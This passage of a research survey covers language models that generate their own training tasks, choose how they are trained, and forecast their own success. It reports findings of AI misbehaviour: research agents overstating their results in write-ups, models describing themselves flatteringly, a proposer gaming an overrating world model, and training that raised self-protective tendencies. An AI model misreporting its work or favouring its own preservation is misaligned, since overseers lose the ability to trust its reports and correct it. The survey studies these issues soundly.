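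To check the labels, DiagEvo adds a second test to R-Zero's filter. The most common answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so the system drops a question with a 6–5 split among twelve answers but keeps one with 6–3. On a shared set of questions with human-checked answers, 65% of majority answers were correct after five rounds without memory or the new test. Memory raised this to 72%, and the test to 75%. The filter cannot catch a mistake that the solver makes consistently. *J-Zero* (2026) has a trained judge score the answers instead, which extends self-play to open-ended tasks but makes it depend on the judge's accuracy.

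A system can avoid voting when a task has a checkable result. In Liu, Belli and colleagues' *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer carries out a task in a simulated environment before setting it, and the system saves the final state to check the solver's result against. The difficulty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's but is based on whether the solver actually succeeds. The system also saves intermediate states and gives partial credit for reaching them, so the solver can learn from a hard task even when all its attempts fail, as long as some get further than others. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the trained agent succeeded 59.7% of the time, close to the 62.7% of an agent trained on human-written tasks.

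Knowing when to stop is still a problem. Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to pick the best round, and suggest that a future system could decide when to stop based on its active causes and how much its answers agree. But both signals depend on majority votes, and if a solver keeps learning its own mistakes, its answers can become more consistent even as fewer are correct.

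## Language models that choose how they are trained

In self-play training, a language model generates its own practice tasks, but people still choose the training method, its settings and the reward. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this improvement will stall unless the learner makes these decisions itself. They call this ability metacognitive learning and divide it into three parts.

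- Metacognitive knowledge is what the system knows about its own abilities, the demands of each task and the merits of different ways of learning.
- Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn next and how to learn it.
- Metacognitive evaluation is checking progress and judging whether the plan worked, so that the next plan can be better.

A runner who takes up basketball might know that she has endurance but poor ball control, plan to drill passes before tactics, and look for a coach once her passing stops improving.

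Each part is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if a mechanism that people designed makes them. People build every agent, so the distinction depends on who has control during the learning. The distinction isn't always sharp. MAGELLAN, for example, estimates its agent's competence, but people fixed the formula that turns the estimates into a choice of goal. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, counting a model as self-improving if the loop runs automatically once deployed, whoever designed it.

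### STaR and Voyager

Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why a fixed mechanism eventually fails. First, the tasks change. Training a model on its own correct answers works for mathematics, where a program can check them, but does little for fine motor skills. Second, the model changes. Its ability to produce solutions can outgrow its ability to check them, and then a loop that relies on the model's own checking stops helping.

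STaR, a system from 2022, is their example of mostly extrinsic metacognition. It starts with a few worked solutions and a large set of problems with answers but no reasoning. The model attempts the problems and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it fails, it gets the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model never assesses its abilities, picks its problems or checks whether the method still works.

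Voyager (2023) is a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. It keeps a library of skills, each a short program, and chooses tasks that are new but within reach, based on what it can already do. So its knowledge and much of its planning are intrinsic. It also counts the skills and items it has acquired, but it never changes how it learns. It learns every skill through the same loop of exploring and storing programs.

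Voyager did better than versions with an expert-designed curriculum, which is good evidence for letting an agent choose its tasks. Comparing Voyager with STaR gives much weaker evidence, because STaR changes a model's weights to solve reasoning problems, while Voyager adds programs to a library to play a game. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and say that the advantage of intrinsic metacognition still needs systematic tests. They also found that few systems, if any, revised how they learn. The self-editing programs in *Hyperagents*, which could rewrite their own improvement procedure, are a later exception.

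### Sharing control with people

Liu and van der Schaar don't want the agent to control everything. An agent on its own could get stuck in a loop that teaches it nothing, or develop goals that people do not share. But people who had to supervise every step would slow the learning down. The two therefore suggest three ways of sharing control:

- people and the agent divide the decisions according to what each does well;
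- people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them;
- people hand over control gradually as the agent proves reliable, much as students move from school to independent research.

Agents that train other models provide some evidence on what human guidance adds. The PostTrainBench test gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent fixed routines for preparing data, training, evaluating, and keeping a log to plan from. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average score was 26.9 with the routines and 23.2 without them. The untrained models scored 7.5, and the versions trained by their developers scored 51.1.

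The most valuable routine made the agent use a single training program instead of picking or writing its own. On one of the four small models, the agent scored 32.6 with all the routines, 26.7 with none, and 20.2 with all but this one. Removing the log and the planning routine instead lowered the score to 24.1. Extrinsic control can therefore help an agent that would otherwise choose badly, although GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model and a stronger one might need less help.

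### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

The agents in that experiment trained other models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which a model decides how to train itself. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes training settings, and learns from experience which self-edits work. The main experiment tested how well the model remembered facts from short passages. It used two nested loops. The first two steps below make up the inner loop, and the last two make up the outer loop.

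1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. From a passage about a bridge that replaced a ferry in 1890, it might write that people crossed the river by boat in 1880.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the score of the self-edit.
4. The system repeats this with five self-edits per passage, and trains the original model to write more like the best of the five.

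The table shows the share of questions that a model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's list, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
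| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. Of those 13.5 points, 6.2 came from having the model write a list at all, and 7.3 came from the outer loop, where the model learns to write better lists. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. The lists became more detailed over the rounds in the example that Zweiger and colleagues print, and they found that asking for longer lists also helped. The outer loop improved on those longer lists by a similar margin, so it taught the model more than to write at greater length.

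The model does not predict how a self-edit will turn out. It cannot inspect its own weights, and its only input when it writes a self-edit is the passage. Its knowledge of how it learns is a habit of writing in ways that worked before. This knowledge goes out of date, because a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore score every self-edit on the current version.

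### Choosing training settings for puzzles

In a second experiment, the self-edit contained training settings. The tasks came from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A model with 1 billion parameters chose how to make more examples from the ones given, for instance by rotating or flipping them. It also chose the size of the training steps, the number of passes through the data, and whether to learn from all the text or only the answers.

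The model practised on 11 puzzles. It then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Without the outer loop, 20% did. The model solved none of the puzzles without extra training and all of them with settings chosen by people.

The last figure is 100% partly because the researchers kept only puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The people used the same settings for every puzzle. A model could therefore do well here by learning one good combination and repeating it, so the result does not show that it can tell which settings a particular puzzle needs.

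### What the trials cost

Scoring a self-edit takes much longer than checking a mathematics answer because it requires training and testing a model. This took 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, with small models and very short training runs. One round of 50 passages with five self-edits each therefore takes two to three hours if the system runs them one after another.

Training with SEAL also causes forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a series of passages to the same model, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. The reward doesn't discourage this, because each self-edit is scored on only one passage. They suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks.

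People supplied the questions and correct answers for every passage. The researchers propose that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view, which would let it learn from any text. But the model would then have some control over how its success is measured, and could earn a high score by asking easy questions.

### Forecasting a training run

A learner that could foresee the result of training would need fewer trials. In November 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 real training runs and showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code. The forecaster predicted the rest. A forecast's skill is one minus the ratio of its error to the error from repeating the last value seen. If the forecast's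 error is 0.03 and the error from repeating the last value is 0.10, the skill is 0.7.

The researchers compared 11 language models with several other methods, including programs that extend a curve using no information about the experiment. The runs covered pretraining (the first, long stage of training on text), fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and training on rewards. A fourth group of runs had been posted online, often with sparse records.

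| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Training on rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted online | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Knowing about the experiment hardly helped the models forecast smooth pretraining curves. It helped more with noisy reward curves, where adding the description and code raised the skill of Claude Opus 5 from 0.33 to 0.43. When GPT-5.6 Sol also saw three complete runs with similar settings, its error on loss curves fell by 39%, so McCarthy's journal of past actions would be useful to such a forecaster. Letting the models run code and search the literature brought little improvement and cost 2 to 18 times as much.

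None of the methods could reliably predict when a run was about to fail. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the language models detected 36% of the failures and a simpler statistical model detected 41%.

The researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a line of code that froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. The visible part of the curve could not reveal this change, and picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. But the change was the same in every pair, so one correct judgement was enough to get them all right. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the effect's size is better evidence of understanding. It predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual rise was 0.116.

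Forecasts like these can save computing time. In each of ten sets of pretraining runs, the researchers continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. On average, the chosen run finished very close to the best in its set. Continuing the runs that were ahead at the time would have taken at least 50% more computation to reach the same result. For fine-tuning and reward training, which SEAL and the self-play systems use, the forecasts were no better than continuing the runs that were ahead.

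### Predicting the effects of one's own training

All those runs belonged to other models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (October 2026) asked models about the side effects of their own training. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning it to claim that it is sentient increased its tendency to protect itself.

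The researchers chose 24 traits and fine-tuned each of three models on one trait at a time, using 50 example answers. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models on all 24 traits. Separately, each of the three models predicted whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. The table compares predictions with results by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the effects in exactly the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to the actual order.

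| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Average side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |

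Claude Opus 5.5 predicted Qwen3.5-9B better than Qwen predicted itself, even though Claude made a single set of forecasts for all three models and had no results to work from. Claude is far more capable, so this comparison cannot show whether Qwen has information about itself that Claude lacks. The fourth row is stronger evidence against the value of Qwen's self-predictions. Its method ignores which trait the training is for and relies on the fact that almost any fine-tuning pushes a given model in the same directions. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to drift back towards the way it behaved before its developers trained it as an assistant. A few measurements of that drift gave much better predictions than the model did.

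Chance affects these figures, because the researchers trained each model only once per trait and relied mainly on one language model for the scores. No prediction could therefore be perfect, but the 0.71 in the last row shows that much of the effect was predictable. The study did not ask a leading model to predict its own training, and one might do better than a model with 9 billion parameters.

### Learning which changes to propose

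The best predictions in that study came from measurements on other models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such measurements systematically in a system called LM2LM, which trains a proposer with 27 billion parameters to suggest changes to how other language models learn.

Testing every suggestion would be far too expensive, so LM2LM replaces most of the tests with forecasts. The researchers estimate that an ordinary training run for the proposer would involve 25,600 suggestions. If each test took 45 hours on a graphics processor, testing them all would take 1,152,000 hours and cost more than $16 million.

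1. The proposer reads a description of a target model, how it is currently trained and the results of earlier experiments. It then suggests a change, for example to the network's structure or the optimiser.
2. GPT-6 Sol reads the suggestion along with records of real experiments, and predicts how much the change would improve the target. The researchers call this part a research world model.
3. The proposer trains on the predicted improvements, with a bonus for variety and a penalty for repeating old suggestions.
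4. Three times during training, the system carries out the suggestions with the highest predictions and adds the true results to the records.

It starts with 100 real experiments and ends with 200. The researchers then tested the proposer on new targets by training them with its suggestions. Four target families were ordinary language models, which write text one piece after another, and four were diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes. The two columns of gains below use different units, so gains can only be compared within a column.

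| Source of the suggestions | Average gain, ordinary models | Suggestions that did harm, ordinary models | Average gain, diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer before training | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| The same, shown 300 experiments | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 experiments | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| Proposer fine-tuned on 300 experiments | −12.19 | 71.5% | −3.09 |
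| The same, successful experiments only | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

LM2LM achieved the largest average gains and cost about $56,000, including the proposer's training. On ordinary models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiments in only 52% of individual comparisons, and more of its suggestions did harm. Its lead there came from larger successes rather than more frequent ones. On a family of models excluded from its training, its average gain was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for the best alternative.

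In a longer run without the real experiments of the fourth step, the world model's forecasts became misleading, because the proposer learned to make suggestions that the world model overrated. By the end, the world model picked the better of two suggestions only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 61% when the real experiments were included. In one case it predicted that a change of optimiser would help, when the change did harm. Without corrections, the proposer came to include that change in 79% of its suggestions for the models concerned. After the first round of real tests, the share fell to 8%.

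LM2LM's records and forecasts describe how other models respond to training, and don't describe the proposer itself. To use the method on itself, the proposer would need experiments on models like itself, which would cost much more than experiments on small models.

### Two tests of research agents

Two tests from October 2026 gave models more of a researcher's work, and their results appear to be opposite. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, in which the research group Epoch AI tests whether a model can discover a new training method.

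| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Get better results on eight set problems | Find a training method that is new to the model |
| Who writes the code | A separate coding agent, the same for every model | The agent under test |
| Human standard | 24 experts with the same computing budget | A recent published method that the model had never seen |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | 15% of the published method's gain |

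The most successful model in TasteVal was Claude Opus 5.5, which was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to get what the experts got from 40. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end puts the model ahead. Efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

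The method in InnovationEval was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it.

The results are compatible because the tests reward different things. TasteVal attributes progress on its problems to "shallow and moderate optimization rather than novel ideas". A model can do well by choosing sensible experiments on known techniques, and the coding agent handles most of the practical difficulties. InnovationEval requires an agent to come up with a new idea and carry it out. The human standards also differ. TasteVal's experts had a limited budget for a problem they had just received, while InnovationEval's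 standard is a published method, one that worked out of many that researchers have tried. Differences between the models may also explain part of the gap, since Opus 5.5 was not one of the two that Epoch AI tested without knowledge of the method.

Other experiments have had similar results. The company Prime Intellect had several models compete, without internet access, to speed up training. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

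Unlike TasteVal and Prime Intellect's contest, Anthropic's TASTE tests whether a model can tell which research is worth doing. The model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agree with them about 77% of the time.

The agents in InnovationEval also overstated their achievements in their write-ups, hence Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". These overstatements do little damage in a test, because people measure the results themselves. But an agent that planned its own training from such write-ups would keep methods that barely work and stop looking for better ones.

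## Testing whether language models know what they can do

An agent that exaggerates its results may still correctly identify which of its attempts went well, because estimating how often it succeeds and identifying which tasks it succeeds on are separate abilities. Calibration is the agreement between the agent's stated probabilities of success and its actual success rates. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will succeed on than to tasks it will fail.

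Suppose a model forecasts a 0.8 probability of success on each of five tasks and solves four of them. It forecasts 0.6 on each of five others and solves one. Its average forecast is 70% but it solves 50%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers can measure its discrimination with the AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one solved and one failed task in which the solved task had the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Of the 25 pairs here, 16 are in the right order, eight are tied and one is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

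A learner needs discrimination to rank tasks for practice. If it were choosing its weakest tasks, it would correctly pick the second five, even though the forecast of 0.6 is far too high for them. Deciding whether to attempt a task also requires calibration. If a success earns a dollar and a failure costs one, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 0.5. This model would attempt all ten tasks and earn nothing overall, while a model with the same ranking but forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 would attempt only the first five and earn three dollars. Rules that select tasks of intermediate difficulty for practice need calibration too, because with this model's forecasts they would treat tasks it solves one time in five as nearly even bets.

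Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to tell which tasks the model can solve. If a model predicts a 0.6 chance of success on tasks it solves only 20% of the time, anyone with a record of its results can replace 0.6 with 0.2 and keep the ranking of tasks the same. Recalibration doesn't help a model that gives every task 0.5 and solves half of them, because its forecasts are already calibrated but are useless for choosing between tasks.

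The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. With the corrected forecasts it would score 0.16.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

This research usually starts from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), that paper introduced a measure called P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But answering a question takes one step, while an agent repairing a program may take dozens, and any of them can go wrong.

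In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested how well models forecast their own success on short and long tasks. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance between problems they would solve and problems they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at forecasting, except in the Claude family, where calibration and discrimination seemed to improve with capability.

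The second experiment tested how models act on their forecasts. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and the model could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn work down, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it had not got better at telling which tasks it could solve. It already had some idea which tasks were harder and only had to become more cautious to profit from that knowledge. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts, so the poor results came from the forecasts. All of them stayed overconfident, even after seeing themselves fail about half the time.

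Experience within a task improved the models' forecasts less than the researchers expected. Ten models worked on 499 real software problems and, after every action, forecast again whether they would succeed. Only four were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling the problems they would solve from those they would fail. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on those they would fail.

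These models are no longer current. The first two experiments also turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before giving its forecast. Kaddour and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 100 harder software tasks. They asked a second agent, running on the same model as the one doing the task, for forecasts before, during and after the work.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
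|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success predicted after reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work began | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after reviewing the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini was even more confident before the work began, with an average forecast of 99%. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures beforehand than when they reviewed the result. With 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance, but one case suggests how they might arise. Before an agent tried to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer raised this to 82% after seeing plausible-looking code, but the code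 failed.

Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but its confidence dropped slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but not always for the same reason. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by 11 points on successful work and 12 points on failed work, so they were hardly any better at separating successes from failures. A simple statistical correction of its original forecasts gave much better calibration. Claude lowered its forecasts by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which would make them better at separating the two if the result held up in a larger test.

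Small models are worse than large ones at predicting what they can do. In October 2026, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary) compared two models of about 9 billion parameters with GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The models made their predictions from the task description alone.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
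|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier test | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Overconfidence, easier test | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Success rate, harder test | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Overconfidence, harder test | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

On the easier test, the small models had Brier scores between 0.30 and 0.40, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by always giving its average success rate, though that would have required knowing the rate in advance.

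The small models also had trouble recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task on the easier test. For 85% of the tasks, at least one attempt was correct. Tmax-9B picked a correct attempt for 55% of tasks and GLM-5.2 for 65%, while a random choice would have been right for 42%. A small model that chose which of its own attempts to train on would therefore often train on failures.

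### Training the forecasts

A model can learn to forecast better if its reward depends on the outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent with 7 billion parameters state, at every step, the probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent then received the reward

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent does best on average by giving its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.2, a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.68 on average, while a forecast of 0.2 earns 0.84.

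In a first experiment, the agent trained on recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping. Its discrimination rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Some of this discrimination requires little self-knowledge. An attempt that is still going after forty steps, for example, will probably fail. A predictor that used only how far the attempt had gone and how much the agent had written reached 0.79–0.86, and did better than the trained agent in two of the three settings. Some of the trained agent's discrimination remained after Hathidara removed the effect of these two clues, whereas the untrained agent's fell almost to chance.

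A second experiment trained the agent while it carried out household tasks. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not get worse at the tasks. Hathidara then separated two kinds of foresight that an overall score combines. From its first step, the trained agent could tell which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Choosing practice tasks requires the first kind, while deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again requires the second.

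### Whether a forecast is about the model that makes it

One terminal task involved setting up a server with password tokens. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated its own chance of solving it at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The forecast may have been a reasonable estimate of the task's difficulty for a good model, but it did not reflect the difference in ability between the two models.

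A model has privileged self-knowledge if it is more accurate about itself than a predictor without access to it could be. An accurate forecast does not demonstrate this, because an outsider might have made the same forecast. Earlier evidence, such as Qwen3.5-9B's poor forecasts of the side effects of its own training, gave reason to doubt that models have such knowledge. On the simpler question of whether an answer is right, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training a Qwen and a Llama model to predict their own and each other's mistakes. In one comparison Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, and in another the two did about equally well, so neither had an advantage in judging itself.

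The largest study so far is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026), which looked at behaviour more broadly. It used nine sets of tests and nine underlying models, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. One set of tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers measured this rate separately for each school or university subject, then asked the model to predict the rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates.

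They then changed only who the question was about. The table gives average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but having a model predict itself did not. When models saw their own measured results on other parts of a test, their predictions reached 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 from the same results. Simply averaging the other models' measured behaviour gave 0.53.

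The last column of the table makes the other models look slightly better than they are, because averaging several answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

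This result means more for some tests than for others, because a model can have special knowledge of itself only where it differs from other models. On the test of ability, about 96% of the reliably measurable variation was common to all the models, as mostly the same subjects were hard for them. A model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the average of other models' scores and 0.43 with its own forecast from the exact questions. Other models' results may therefore be more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty than the model's own forecasts. The stronger evidence against privileged self-knowledge comes from tests of whether agents keep to a company's rules, where most of the variation was specific to each model. The models' forecasts about themselves were still weak (0.11 and 0.22), and other models' answers were as accurate or better.

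The only clear effect of mentioning the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they predicted higher ability scores for themselves. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones, as far as the test could detect.

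One hint of self-knowledge was that models shown the exact questions added a little information beyond the average of other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.12 after controlling for that average). This information could also have come from a careful reading of the questions.

### What training can add

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. One kind of record showed how often the model agreed with statements of a certain type. After fine-tuning, all four were much better at predicting their own tendency to agree, even for types of statement left out of the training. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

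The skill transferred only partly to other tests. The models' descriptions of themselves improved on a test of demographic bias, but fine-tuning had also made three of the four models behave more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict. This accounted for 0.12 of Gemma's gain of 0.41. The rest may be real self-knowledge. There was no consistent gain on tests of ability or of whether the models give in to objections.

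From a second kind of record, the models learned to predict details of their answer to a single question, such as the answer's second word. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 46% to 74% on new kinds of question, but became no better at predicting its general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. While a model reads a question, its internal activity already contains much of its answer, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. That activity does not include how often the model would succeed over a thousand different questions. The model would have to memorise that rate, and memorised rates do not carry over to new topics.

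*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) reported wider gains. Its benchmark includes several kinds of question, such as how likely the model is to answer a problem correctly and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. Raw scores can be misleading because if prompt changes alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". The researchers therefore measure skill as the improvement over the best such fixed answer.

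Current models had some skill but made simple mistakes. In one case, adding a misleading fact to an easy arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine attempts out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

Zeng and colleagues then rewarded three smaller models for correct predictions about themselves, using questions from about 100 datasets. How far the gains carried over depended on what changed:

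- On new datasets with the same kinds of question, all three models improved after practising a mixture of them.
- Practice on one kind of question often helped with other kinds, but unevenly. Training the models to imitate correct answers, instead of rewarding them, did not carry over reliably.
- Practice at predicting how a judge would score a long conversation after a change to it helped two models on the short questions and made the third worse.

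Transfer was wider still in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). Its system finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and edits the prompt to look for the cause. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Two models learned to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved on new cases, on conversations from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, which they had never been trained on.

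Neither study found reliable evidence that the trained models were introspecting. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same data about each other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues found that the stronger Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. A different pair of models did show an advantage in predicting themselves on one kind of question.

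### Three sources of a correct self-report

Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will solve 30% of a set of geometry problems. It may have based the prediction on text about how language models struggle with geometry, or on its own earlier results, which it was shown or trained on. Or its internal activity may differ between problems it can and can't solve, and it may be able to report that difference. The prediction is equally accurate in all three cases, so any of them would satisfy a specification that requires only an accurate self-model.

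The source of a model's predictions about its own abilities matters when conditions change. General knowledge about models fails if the model is unusual, and records of its past performance fail on new kinds of task or after further training. A model could detect changes that nobody has measured yet only if it had access to its own current state. Researchers use several controls to narrow down which source a model is using.

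| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question about AI models in general | The answer is general knowledge about models |
| Predict from other models' results on the same tasks | The tasks are equally hard for all models |
| Give another model the same record of past results | Anyone could work it out from the record |
| Train another model on the same data about the first | Anyone could learn it from the data |

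If the control model predicts the first model's behavior as well as the first model does, general knowledge is enough to explain the result. If the control does worse, the result is harder to interpret, because the control may just be less capable. Researchers therefore have each model predict both itself and the other, and look for pairs in which each predicts itself better than the other model does. Cases where the two models behave differently are the most informative, since general knowledge would give the same prediction for both.

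Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide the best evidence so far that a model can draw on its own processing. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one question to another. Copies that changed the answer usually changed the model's report about its answer in the same direction (correlation 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in a model that had learned to give such reports without this link to its current behaviour.

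This shows that the model has access to the answer it is about to give, which is different from knowing whether that answer is right. A model could report with certainty that it will answer 12 without detecting that the correct answer is 15. Its internal activity may not always indicate whether an answer is right, either. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one.

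Other models cannot easily read such information from outside. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for inspecting another model's internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions of how that model would respond to edited prompts. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

A learner that chooses its own tasks can, like MAGELLAN, manage without privileged self-knowledge if it has good records. Such knowledge would be most useful where records are missing, for instance on a kind of task the learner has never tried.

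### Why self-models go out of date

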